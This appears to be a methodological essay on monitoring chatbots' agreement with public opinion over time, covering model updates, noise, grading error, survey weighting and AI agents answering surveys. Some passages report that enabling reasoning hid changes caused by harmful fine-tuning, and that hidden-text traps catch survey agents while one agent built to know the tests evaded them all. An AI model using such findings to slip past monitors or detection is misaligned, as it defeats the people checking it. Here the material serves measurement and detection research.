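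A chatbot's answers can change even when its model has not. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) lists other parts of a chatbot that can alter its answers: input and output filters, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), web search, and memory of the user's earlier chats. To isolate the model, researchers should query a dated version with a fixed system prompt and with web search and memory turned off. Researchers tracking what ordinary users see have to leave all of these parts on, so they can attribute a change only to the service as a whole.

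### Sudden steps and a control model

For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) queried 12 models almost daily from July 23 to November 12. They asked 573 questions in 22 ways each, for a total of more than 12,000 versions. Some of the questions, such as the date of the election, had answers that campaign news should not affect. Eight of the models had no internet access, so news can't be the reason if their answers changed.

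The researchers turned each response into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, and tracked how far it lay from that model's average response to the question. This distance showed sudden, lasting changes on September 3, September 24 and October 2. The October change appeared only for GPT-4o and is explained by OpenAI having just redirected that name from the May version to the August version. The September changes remain unexplained. The September 3 change affected several Claude and GPT models but not Gemini 1.0 Pro, and it was prominent in election predictions but not in questions about the election process.

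Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the models whose responses shifted on September 3, even though Cen and colleagues queried it by a dated identifier. Rival companies are unlikely to update their models on the same day, so a change in the researchers' software is another possible cause, though the study's Perplexity model did switch versions on that date. The shift may also have been too slight to affect an agreement score. When asked to predict the vote by gender, Claude declined both before and after September 3, but afterward it started its refusals with an apology.

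The study's procedure could also hide changes. To save money, the researchers limited responses to 128 tokens, or word fragments. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web access seemed unaffected by the steps, but the limit had cut off many of its responses before they reached an answer, which made them look alike.

An unchanged open-weight model can help to settle such cases. Its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so a research team can keep a copy and run it indefinitely on its own computers. If this control model's answers to frozen questions shift on the same day as the other models' answers, the cause is probably in the team's own setup. Small shifts are weak evidence, though. Kaplan found that measurements of the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 percentage points between rented servers.

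### What updates have changed

The best-known early comparison is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. One task was to decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

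Most of GPT-4's drop in accuracy came from how it handled the prompt's request to reason step by step. The March version reasoned as asked, writing 638 characters on average. The June version wrote about four characters and called nearly every number composite. With a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. The same update lowered accuracy by 33 points with one prompt and 9 with another, so the result of a replay is specific to its prompt.

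Chen and colleagues also measured mismatch, or how often two versions gave different final answers to the same prompt. On a task that involved counting numbers with a certain arithmetic property, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by less than 18 points, yet 77% of its answers changed. An agreement score can also hide many changed answers when gains on some questions offset losses on others.

They also found that GPT-4 had become less willing to answer opinion-survey questions. This matters for scores that exclude refusals, such as Santurkar and colleagues'. If the new model refuses some questions altogether, its average covers a different set of questions from the old model's, so a model change has caused a mix change. Researchers can guard against this by scoring only the questions that both versions answered and reporting refusal rates separately.

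More recent studies have tracked models' political opinions. Aksoy and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 using 4,000 questionnaire answers in total and found that the newer versions appeared less left-leaning. *Changing Tunes* (2026) asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions on 12 political topics every week for 36 weeks. The models generally stayed neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a new version came out, and they hedged more over time. These findings don't show whether agreement with the public improved, because a shift to the right raises agreement on questions where the model starts to the left of the public and lowers it where the model is already to the right.

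An average can also miss a large change in how a model treats different users. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) had scripted users reveal their politics in small talk and then ask whether abortion should be legal. The same AI grader scored answers from two versions of xAI's Grok on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). When Grok 3 took a position in February 2026, it tended to side with the user, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3's answers to strong liberals scored between 3.9 and 4.7, but it still sided with strong conservatives, scoring 0.83. With refusals counted as a neutral 5, the overall average fell only from 5.10 to 4.72.

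Grok 3 is no longer available, and the comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved the earlier conversations. In some replays, researchers can use saved answers in place of a retired model. They can compare the saved answers with those a later population gives to the same questions, or have a new grader score them. But they cannot get the old model's answer to a question that nobody asked while it was available.

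Continuous monitoring builds up such an archive. Metaxa and Engler's AI Watchman project queries models every week about hundreds of social topics. In August 2025 it recorded a possible sharp rise in how often GPT-4.1 refused prompts about Israel. In September, while Texas lawmakers were considering limits on abortion medication, GPT-5 began to refuse more prompts about abortion, but its refusal rate returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler caution that the data do not prove a causal link to these events. A tracker with widely spaced waves would either miss a week-long change or mistake it for a lasting one.

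### Random variation and the null test

Even when the model version, prompt and settings stay the same, a model may answer differently from one run to the next. Researchers often set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero, but Cen and colleagues saw answers vary irregularly even then. The amount of variation depends on the model. Huang and Lee repeated each query ten times and measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when all runs agree. On a question about vaccine safety, alpha was about 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini.

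If a model answers yes with probability $m$ and researchers ask $n$ times, the standard error of its percentage is $\sqrt{m(1-m)/n}$. At 75% and 100 runs, this is 4.3 points for one model and 6.1 points for the difference between two such models. Averaging the difference over 100 questions reduces its standard error to about 0.6 points. Both snapshots need the same number of runs, because extra noise in a model's percentages tends to lower its agreement with humans.

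Kaplan measures this noise with a null test, in which the same model answers all the questions twice. The true difference is zero, so any observed difference is noise. He studied safety-related behaviour, not agreement with people, but the method also applies to agreement. One set of 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, tested whether a model turns down offers of more resources or access than its task requires. Across 40 versions of two small open-weight models, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

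He then changed the models in a controlled way by fine-tuning them (training them further) on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful advice from 0 to 100%. If a test misses the changes caused by large shares of harmful advice, it can't be trusted when it detects no change elsewhere. Someone tracking agreement could run a similar check with less work by replacing, say, 5 or 10% of one model's answers with another's and checking that the score moves by the amount the formula predicts.

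The third element is the smallest detectable shift, which Kaplan defines as the change that a test at the 5% significance level would detect 80% of the time. This equals 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80%). For his two models, it ranged from about 3 to 11 points on the questions about resources. Suppose a replay covers 100 questions, and the differences between the old and new models have a standard deviation of 8 points across questions. The standard error of the average is then 0.8 points, and the smallest detectable shift is 2.2 points. Detecting a 1-point shift would take about 500 questions. These calculations treat the questions as a sample from a larger set. If only these 100 matter, the only uncertainty is run-to-run noise, which more repetitions will reduce.

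When a test finds no change, the analyst also reports how large a change would still be consistent with the data. "No change detected, and any change is at most 3 points either way" is much more informative than "no change detected" alone.

### Wording, order and format

Minor changes to the prompt can change a score as much as an update does. Vasilyev shuffled the items each day but used the same order for both of that day's runs. Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on a scale from −5 to +5, depending on the chatbot. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20, most likely because of the new order, though this design can't fully separate the effect of the order from that of a day passing. Over the next 24 days the difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14, except for Mistral, so reshuffling the list apparently mattered about as much as several weeks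 of drift.

Huang and Lee's experiments with vaccine questions show why a tracker cannot correct for a new prompt with one standard adjustment. The table converts their changes in Wasserstein distance into points of agreement:

| Change | Question | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal survey-style prompt | Federal oversight | +3.7 | −1.9 |
| Respondent's income given as a bracket | Vaccine safety | −3.0 | +3.3 |
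| Same prompt, one to two months later | Vaccine safety | +2.1 | −1.1 |

Claude's kappa on the oversight question still rose. Kappa rose in 23 of the study's 24 comparisons between prompts, but the effect on the distribution of answers varied from model to model. A team that adopted the formal prompt because it improved kappa would record a fall in Claude's distributional agreement without any model update. When Huang and Lee tested the two parts of the formal prompt separately, they found that listing the respondent's details as labelled fields brought Claude's distribution closer to the real one, while the formal wording moved it further away.

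These opposite movements also limit what a control model can do. It can reveal that the procedure has changed, but subtracting its shift from another model's score is valid only if the procedure affects both equally, and GPT-5.4-mini and Claude did not even shift in the same direction. The last row of the table could reflect model updates released under unchanged names or variation between runs, and Huang and Lee say they cannot tell which from their data.

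A better way to introduce a new procedure is to run the old snapshot under both versions:

$$\underbrace{S(M_1, \text{new}) - S(M_1, \text{old})}_{\text{procedure change}} + \underbrace{S(M_2, \text{new}) - S(M_1, \text{new})}_{\text{model change}} = S(M_2, \text{new}) - S(M_1, \text{old})$$

where "old" and "new" refer to the procedure. This matters most when researchers change the way they obtain a distribution. If a tracker switched from reading off option probabilities to asking for written percentages in the same wave as an update, the switch alone could add as much as the 11 points that separated the two methods for Qwen2.5-72B. The same approach works for a new order of answer options.

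### Reasoning settings

Many current models can reason at length before they answer, and users can often shorten this reasoning or turn it off. Kaplan found that this setting can determine whether a change is visible. The table shows how many percentage points the share of acceptable answers about resources and access fell for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

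| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

A model trained on 75% harmful advice was indistinguishable from the baseline with reasoning on, but gave acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often with reasoning off. Internal activity measured before any reasoning also shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice increased. In a separate experiment with 75% harmful advice, 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change, reducing the drop in acceptable answers from 21 points to 5.

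The cause is still uncertain. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also restore the effect of the model's original safety training. A ceiling effect contributes, because with reasoning even the baseline gave close to 100% acceptable answers, but it could not hide a difference of 30 points. Kaplan tested only small models and changes he had made himself, so the size of the effect in a commercial update is unknown.

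A replay should run each snapshot with reasoning on and again with it off, if the models allow it. If the setting changes along with the date, the result is hard to interpret. In a pilot with 50 respondents, Huang and Lee found higher agreement for Gemini 3 Flash with its default settings than with reasoning set to zero, but they ran the two tests almost five months apart.

### When a grader's errors cancel

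Free-text answers, unlike multiple-choice answers, need a judge to score them. Cen and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o mini extract percentages from the models' written forecasts of exit polls. Companies also use AI graders to track their own models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 thinking grades answers to about 500 prompts, and reports bias scores about 30% lower for the GPT-5 models than for earlier ones. GPT-5 thinking was also one of the models graded. If a new grader scored a later release, the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones until that grader had rescored the old answers.

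Kaplan argues that an unchanged grader need not be very good, because its biases cancel in a comparison as long as they are the same before and after the update. He cites the null test as direct evidence, since two samples from one model show no difference despite the grader's errors. He makes exceptions for changes that the grader cannot detect at all and for models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

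The argument needs further qualification, even for a simple percentage. Suppose the grader recognises a share $s$ of the answers that really mean yes and wrongly counts a share $f$ of the others as yes. The measured percentage is then

$$\hat m = f + (s - f)\,m \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat m_2 - \hat m_1 = (s - f)(m_2 - m_1)$$

Subtracting one measured rate from the other cancels the constant false-positive term, but the measured change is still the true change multiplied by $s - f$. When Kaplan checked his grader on medical answers already known to be harmful or correct, it recognised 77% of the harmful ones and never flagged a correct one. With $s = 0.77$ and $f = 0$, a true rise of 10 points in harmful advice would be measured as 7.7 points. A null test can't detect this shrinkage because the true difference there is zero, which stays zero when multiplied by $s - f$.

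The problem is worse in an agreement score, because the grader's errors affect only the model's side of the comparison. Suppose 70% of the public says yes, and an update moves the model from 80% yes to 70%. True agreement rises from 90 to 100 points. A grader that misses one yes in ten and makes no other mistakes would record 72% before the update and 63% after it. Measured agreement would fall from 98 to 93, even though the grader had not changed.

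The grader's errors may also depend on the model's style. If a new version hedges more, as *Changing Tunes* found over time, the grader might recognise only 85% of its yes answers, compared with 95% of the old version's. If the model says yes 80% of the time in both waves, its measured rate would then fall from 76% to 68%. The null test would miss this as well, because both of its samples come from the same version.

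To detect such errors, people need to label a sample of answers from each version. Timoneda had a human coder check 700 of the AI graders' classifications. Labeling the old and new models' answers separately would give estimates of $s$ and $f$ for each model, and the corrected percentage is $(\hat m - f)/(s - f)$. In the example with the public at 70%, this correction turns the measured 72% and 63% back into 80% and 70%.

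## Changes in who answers the survey

A replay holds the public fixed, but most trackers survey different people in each wave. In the running example, younger people's share of respondents rose from 50% to 70%, which contributed 3 to 4 points of the score's 5.5-point rise.

### How a pool shifts

The pool of respondents can change when researchers recruit in a new way. For a probability sample, researchers choose whom to invite from a list that covers the population, such as all postal addresses, so everyone has a known chance of selection. For an opt-in sample, people volunteer, usually by joining a website that pays for completed surveys. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports a test in which 29,937 American adults, from three panels of each kind, answered the same questionnaire in 2021. Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues (2026),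 in *Public opinion trends in American society*, warn that if a survey switches from probability to opt-in sampling and its results change, it is unclear whether the cause is a change in opinion or the change in sampling.

Opt-in platforms also differ from one another. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recruited Americans from Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), two websites where researchers pay people for short tasks. The MTurk participants were younger and more willing to give advice about technology, which could affect the results of a survey about AI.

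Falling response rates can shift the pool even if the recruitment method stays the same. Druckman and colleagues report that the response rate of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, fell from 75% in 1976 to 45% in 2024. They stress that a low rate does no harm by itself, because the error depends on how far those who answer differ from those who don't:

$$\bar y_r - \bar y = (1 - r)(\bar y_r - \bar y_n)$$

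Here $r$ is the response rate, $\bar y$ the true average, and $\bar y_r$ and $\bar y_n$ the averages among respondents and nonrespondents. Suppose respondents are always 10 points more favourable to some policy than nonrespondents. The survey then overstates support by 2.5 points at a 75% response rate and by 5.5 points at 45%. If the response rate fell from 75% to 45%, measured support would rise by 3 points even though public opinion had not changed.

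Adding countries has a similar effect, even if every national sample is perfect. If a tracker of DeepSeek-R1 started with the United States and later added Egypt at equal weight, the score would fall from 0.897 to about 0.84, even if the model and people's opinions stayed the same.

### Post-stratification

If researchers know which groups have grown or shrunk in the pool, they can correct for it with post-stratification, which makes each group count by its share of a chosen population:

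$$\hat h_q = \sum_g \pi_g\, o_{gq}$$

Here $o_{gq}$ is still support for topic $q$ within group $g$. The group's share of the target population, $\pi_g$, replaces its share of the pool, $p_g$. This is equivalent to giving each respondent in group $g$ the weight $\pi_g / p_g$.

In wave 2 of the running example, the pool is 70% younger and the target is 50%. Each younger respondent counts 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 times and each older one 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 times. Support for A becomes 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 45 = 60%, and support for B becomes 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 50 = 55%. The wave 2 model, at 75% and 70%, is now 15 points off on both topics, so the score is

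$$0.25 \times 0.85 + 0.75 \times 0.85 = 0.850$$

instead of 0.880. Wave 1 was already half younger and stays at 0.825. With the pool held constant, the rise is 2.5 points instead of 5.5, and those 2.5 points still combine the effects of the model, opinions and question mix.

Analysts must apply the weights to the answers before computing agreement. Suppose a model gives 60% for topic A in wave 2, which is 15 points too low for younger people and 15 too high for older people. Its agreement with each group is 85, and so is the average. But the reweighted public is also at 60%, so the model's agreement with the public is 100. Averaging the group scores measures how well the model matches each group, which may be worth knowing, but switching between the two calculations from one wave to the next would create a 15-point jump.

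Weighting also makes the estimates noisier. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With 1,000 respondents, 700 of them younger, the weights above give an effective sample size of about 840. Weighting therefore reduces precision by as much as losing 160 interviews would, and the loss grows quickly as the respondent pool moves further from the target.

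Researchers have to choose which population to weight the survey to. Weighting every wave to the same age distribution removes every change in the respondents' age mix, including any that comes from real ageing of the population. Updating the targets as new census figures come out removes only the changes caused by recruitment, so the score still reflects the current public. For a tracker of "AI users" there may be no census, so the targets would have to come from another survey with its own errors.

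### Raking to several totals

Post-stratification needs respondents in every group. Six age bands, two sexes, five levels of education and fifty states make 3,000 groups, more than many surveys have respondents. Raking avoids this problem by using only the totals for each characteristic. It adjusts the weights to match the age totals, then the education totals, and so on. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier matches, so the process repeats until the weights match all the totals.

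Suppose the pool is 70% younger and 50% graduates, while the population is 50% younger and 40% graduates. The figures are percentages of the weighted sample:

| | Younger graduates | Younger non-graduates | Older graduates | Older non-graduates | All younger | All graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 40.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 70.0 | 50.0 |
| Match age | 28.6 | 21.4 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 45.2 |
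| Match education | 25.3 | 23.5 | 14.7 | 36.5 | 48.7 | 40.0 |
| Match age | 25.9 | 24.1 | 14.4 | 35.6 | 50.0 | 40.3 |
| Match education | 25.7 | 24.2 | 14.3 | 35.8 | 49.9 | 40.0 |

After two rounds, both totals are within 0.1 points of their targets, but the shares for combinations of age and education may still be wrong. Raking puts younger graduates at about 26% of the sample, but the population might contain 22% or 30%, and either would fit the same totals. If the share is wrong and younger graduates hold distinctive views about AI, the estimate will be wrong too. Researchers who have reliable figures for a combination can add it as another total to match.

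### Multilevel regression for small groups

Weighting can't do much for a group with four respondents, because their average is mostly chance. Multilevel regression with post-stratification, usually shortened to MRP, first estimates opinion in every group with a statistical model, then combines the estimates using population counts. For a yes/no question the model might be

$$\Pr(y_i = 1) = \operatorname{logit}^{-1}\!\left(\beta_0 + \alpha^{\text{age}}_{a[i]} + \alpha^{\text{edu}}_{e[i]} + \alpha^{\text{country}}_{c[i]}\right), \qquad \alpha^{\text{country}}_c \sim N(0, \sigma^2_{\text{country}})$$

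where $a[i]$, $e[i]$ and $c[i]$ are the age band, education and country of respondent $i$, and $\operatorname{logit}^{-1}$ turns any number into a probability. The age and education effects get distributions of the same form. These distributions make the regression "multilevel": they pull the estimate for a small group toward what the rest of the data predict for it. The second step is ordinary post-stratification over all the groups $j$, with $N_j$ people in each and estimated support $\hat\theta_j$:

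$$\hat h = \frac{\sum_j N_j\, \hat\theta_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

A simplified version, on the percentage scale, shows how strong the pull is. A group's own average gets the weight $n\tau^2/(n\tau^2 + s^2)$, where $n$ is its number of respondents, $\tau$ is how much true support typically varies between groups, and $s^2$ is the variance of a single answer. Suppose $\tau = 0.10$, $s^2 = 0.25$, and the rest of the data predict 50% support. If three of a group's four respondents say yes, the group's own 75% gets a weight of 0.14, and the estimate is 53%. If 75 of 100 say yes, with the same prediction, the weight is 0.8 and the estimate is 70%.

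Pulling a small group's estimate toward the general average is sensible for estimating opinion but can mislead someone who tracks agreement group by group. Suppose an AI model answers 50% in both waves, and the survey reaches 4 members of some group in wave 1 and 100 in wave 2, with 75% saying yes each time. The model's measured agreement with the group falls from 97 to 80 because the group's estimate moved away from the general average as its sample grew. Each group's sample size therefore belongs next to its score.

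### What weighting cannot repair

All these methods assume that, within each group, the people who answered resemble those who didn't. If they differ in something the survey didn't measure, the weighted sample can match the population on every listed characteristic and still give a wrong estimate.

Familiarity with AI is an obvious candidate. Take a question on whether chatbots should give medical advice, and suppose that regular chatbot users are more favourable, whatever their age:

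| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Younger people's share of the pool | 50% | 50% |
| Chatbot users' share of each age group | 30% | 60% |
| Support among users | 80% | 80% |
| Support among everyone else | 40% | 40% |
| Overall support | 52% | 64% |
| Model's percentage | 70% | 70% |
| Agreement | 82 | 94 |

Agreement rises by 12 points, although the model is the same and neither users nor non-users have changed their minds. The age distribution is already correct, so every age weight is 1 and weighting by age leaves the result unchanged. A Kitagawa decomposition by age would attribute all 12 points to opinion change.

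If the questionnaire had asked about chatbot use, the analyst could weight users back to 30% and recover the 52%. Pew Research Center (2019) does something similar for its American Trends Panel, a group of randomly recruited adults who take its surveys online. Besides the usual demographics, it weights on volunteering and internet access, because online panels tend to have too few people who are offline or less active in civic life. But chatbot use is also spreading in the population. If the true share of users doubled between the waves, holding it at 30% would hide a real change in the public.

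American election polls have had this problem. Druckman and colleagues explain that Trump supporters have been less likely to accept invitations to probability surveys, and that weighting by education, race, sex and similar characteristics has not been enough to correct for their underrepresentation. The American National Election Studies, one of the country's most careful academic surveys, missed the 2024 presidential vote by about 5.7 points. Opt-in polls generally did as well or better, perhaps because people who regularly take surveys for money are more likely to support Trump. Probability sampling is usually more accurate, but not on questions where people's willingness to respond is correlated with their answers.

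### From telephone to web

A new survey method can attract different people and also change how the same people answer. The second effect is a procedure change. To isolate it, researchers have to assign people to the two methods at random.

Pew Research Center's *From Telephone to the Web* (2015) describes such an experiment. In the summer of 2014, Pew took members of its panel who normally answered online and assigned them at random to the web or to a telephone interviewer. In all, 3,003 people answered 60 questions. The two groups' answers differed by 5.5 percentage points on average, with a range from 0 to 18. These are some of the questions that moved most:

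| Answer | Telephone | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Very satisfied with family life | 62% | 44% |
| Very satisfied with social life | 43% | 29% |
| Gays and lesbians face a lot of discrimination | 62% | 48% |
| Hispanics face a lot of discrimination | 54% | 42% |
| Black people face a lot of discrimination | 54% | 44% |
| Very unfavourable view of Michelle Obama | 16% | 25% |
| Very unfavourable view of Hillary Clinton | 19% | 27% |

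People seem to report happier lives and milder opinions to an interviewer than on a screen. Many other questions showed no effect, including most about religion and all about what respondents had done the day before.

The effect on agreement depends on the percentage the model gives. A model that gives 50% for discrimination against gays and lesbians scores 88 against the telephone answers and 98 against the web answers. A model that gives 62% would drop from 100 to 86.

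A single correction per question would not be reliable either, because the switch from telephone to web affects groups differently. On the web, 37% of white respondents said that black people face a lot of discrimination, compared with 50% by telephone. Among black respondents, the share was higher on the web (86%, compared with 71% by telephone). The overall gap of 10 points therefore depends on the mix of respondents. Answering on the web also raised the share of Republicans who rated Clinton very unfavourably by 17 points, but made no difference among Democrats.

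Pew had a long trend to protect. Between 2009 and 2014 its telephone polls had put the share who saw a lot of discrimination against gays and lesbians at just under two thirds, so the web figure of 48% could have passed for a collapse. Pew Research Center now deals with changes of method in three ways:

- If there is strong evidence that the web answers are more accurate, it breaks the trend, dropping the old figures and publishing only the new ones.
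- If the trend still seems valid, it continues the line but marks the change with a dotted, labelled segment and a note in the text. This was its default for the first years after the move to the web.
- Once several years of web results show that the switch made little difference, it can move the explanation to a footnote.

An agreement chart could use the same conventions. It would also have to show any break in the human data at the same point on every model's line, because every model's score depends on the human answers.

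### The parallel run

In a parallel run, researchers use the old and new methods side by side for one wave. The European Social Survey, which had relied on face-to-face interviews since it began, is doing this in Round 12 (2025/26). According to the European Social Survey's *Data Collection*, each participating country interviews a random half of its sample in person, while the other half completes the questionnaire on the web or on paper. Round 13 will use only the new method. UKRI's *European Social Survey Round 12 Data collection update January 2026* (2026) calls Round 12 a "bridge" wave.

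The bridge separates the effect of the switch from telephone to web from everything else, just as running the old snapshot under both procedures does for the model. Suppose a fixed model gives 50% on a question. Telephone respondents are at 62% in wave 1 and 60% in wave 2, and a parallel web sample in wave 2 is at 47%. The model's agreement scores with these three samples are 88, 90 and 97. Of the 9-point rise, 2 points come from change in the public and 7 from the switch.

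The effect of the switch depends on who takes part as well as how people answer. Pew assigned people who had already joined its panel, so its experiment mainly measured differences in how people answered. The European Social Survey divides its sample before anyone has agreed to take part, and its web and paper approach tends to attract younger and more educated people. Weighting both halves to the same population removes the part of the difference due to age and education. The remaining difference combines differences in how people answered with unmeasured differences in who took part.

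Parallel runs also reduce precision because they divide the sample. With 1,000 people in each half and opinion evenly split, the difference between the halves has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a 4-point effect on one question would be hard to distinguish from chance. In Pew's experiment, most differences below 5 points were not statistically significant. Averaging over many questions makes the overall score more precise, but not the estimate for any single question.

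### Answers written by AI

Some survey answers now come from software instead of people. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) introduces an AI agent that takes surveys by itself. The agent adopts a persona with an age, income, education and home state, remembers its earlier answers, and makes plausible typing mistakes. It passed standard attention checks, questions meant to catch careless respondents and simple bots, in 99.8% of 6,000 attempts.

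For an agreement tracker, such answers do more than add noise. Let $h$ be the true share of people who say yes, $m$ the model's share, and $c$ the proportion of survey answers written by AI. If respondents use the same model that the tracker is evaluating, the measured public is $(1-c)h + cm$, and the measured gap shrinks to

$$\left|m - \big[(1-c)h + cm\big]\right| = (1-c)\,|m - h|$$

When respondents use the model to write their answers, the tracker partly compares the model with itself. Suppose 55% of people would say yes to a question and the model says yes 80% of the time, so true agreement is 75. If the model writes 20% of the answers, the survey reports 60% support and agreement rises to 80. The Wasserstein distance shrinks by the same proportion, so the effect occurs for questions with any number of ordered options. If the share of AI answers grows from wave to wave, agreement rises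 even though no person has changed their view. The effect is smaller or even reversed if respondents use other models or give them personas. If those AI answers were yes only 20% of the time, the survey would report 48% support and agreement would fall to 68.

Post-stratification does not protect against agents answering the survey, because an agent can claim any demographic profile. In the reweighted wave 2 above, an agent that claims to be an older person gets a weight of 1.67. Human fraud causes the same problem. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research showing that some apparent bots were people in other countries who knew little English and filled out surveys for money.

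### How common are they?

Estimates of AI use in answering surveys range from almost none to more than 80%, partly because researchers count different things. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who get help from AI with their answers, people who give an agent a link to a survey, and agents that operate inside a survey platform with no human involved. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second and that the third would be much harder, since platforms check identities and follow accounts over time. One of them works for Prolific, a survey platform, and another used to advise it.

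| Study | What it counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | At least one open-ended answer written with AI | under 10% | over 80% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failed at least one of five AI tests | 6% | 41% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Flagged as an autonomous agent | 1% or less | 11–16% |

Xu and Malkin collected their 250 responses in July and August 2025 and identified AI use mainly from behaviour such as pasting. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested seven platforms and had 211 people take the survey in person, of whom 2.4% failed. The failure rate on Prolific, 6%, was not significantly higher. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents on ten platforms and concluded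 that even the responses it flagged looked more like old-fashioned bots than language models. Prolific paid for that study and supplied its detection tool. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the tool classified all 249 test surveys correctly, but quotes Westwood's objection that outsiders can't verify the results without access to the tool.

MTurk was consistently far worse than the alternatives in these studies, and it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. Elsewhere the effect on agreement is probably small. If the tests of Zhang and colleagues catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, a failure rate of 6% implies that about 3.7% of respondents are agents. In the example with people at 55% and the model at 80%, those agents would add 0.9 points to the score. At MTurk's failure rate, the same calculation gives almost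 10 points. A tracker that switched from MTurk to Prolific between waves might therefore have recorded a sharp fall in agreement only because fewer of its respondents were agents.

Questions about AI are especially vulnerable to distortion when respondents use AI to answer them. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. MTurk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed responses that failed tests for AI use, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

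### How well detection works

Zhang and colleagues tried twelve tests and found five that flagged many AI agents but almost no people. The best test examined typing, looking for unusually fast or even keystrokes and suspicious pasting. Others hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read, or set tasks that are easy for AI but hard for people. Together, the five tests detected every commercial agent running on simple instructions and every agent that independent experts had built without knowing the tests. They were less effective when a person helped the agent. One agent, ChatGPT Atlas, was detected in only two thirds of such runs.

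An agent built with full knowledge of the tests escaped detection every time. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, against 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn a $1 payment. Zhang and colleagues see the time and cost as reasons to doubt that many such agents are in use. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, are less reassured because the cost of running agents has been falling rapidly. They suggest monitoring the whole sample as well as individual respondents. AI answers vary less than human ones, so a growing share of agents should make the answers converge. Convergence is only a warning sign, though, because people's own opinions can also converge.

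AI use is harder to detect from the text alone. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors easily recognise simple AI use but do little better than chance against agents that imitate a whole respondent. Combining several behavioural cues improved detection considerably. Agreement surveys consist mostly of multiple-choice questions, which leave no typing to analyse. Adding one or two open-ended questions gives researchers keystrokes to examine, even if nobody scores the text.

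Attempts to stop participants from using AI have had mixed results. Xu and Malkin found no AI use among Prolific participants they asked not to use it, although use on Prolific was already low. Disabling copy and paste on MTurk reduced AI use but made the data worse in other ways.

AI can influence survey answers without contaminating them. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) distinguish AI-written answers from "spillover", in which people's experience with AI changes how they behave. If someone changed their mind about abortion after discussing it with a chatbot last month, the survey should record their new opinion. But a respondent who pastes the question into the chatbot during the survey may not be reporting an opinion of their own.

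Screening can distort a trend if it starts partway through. Suppose a fifth of the answers are AI-written in both waves of the example above. Without screening, agreement is 80 each time. If the researchers adopt a perfect detector in wave 2, the score drops to 75, which is the correct figure but looks like a decline. They can avoid this by saving keystroke records and other evidence from every wave, so they can apply a new detector to the old responses, or by publishing the score with and without the flagged responses.

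## Changes in what people think

In the running example, support for topic A rose by 5 points among both younger and older people, which added between 1.25 and 2.5 points to the agreement score. Two surveys of different people can detect such a rise, but they cannot show whether a few people changed their minds permanently, many people moved in both directions, or young adults with different views replaced people who died.

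### What each survey design can show

A repeated cross-section measures only net change, the difference between two totals. A panel also shows gross change, meaning how many people moved each way. Suppose support for a policy rises from 55% to 60%. Both of these panels fit those totals:

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes both times | 54% | 35% |
| No, then yes | 6% | 25% |
| Yes, then no | 1% | 20% |
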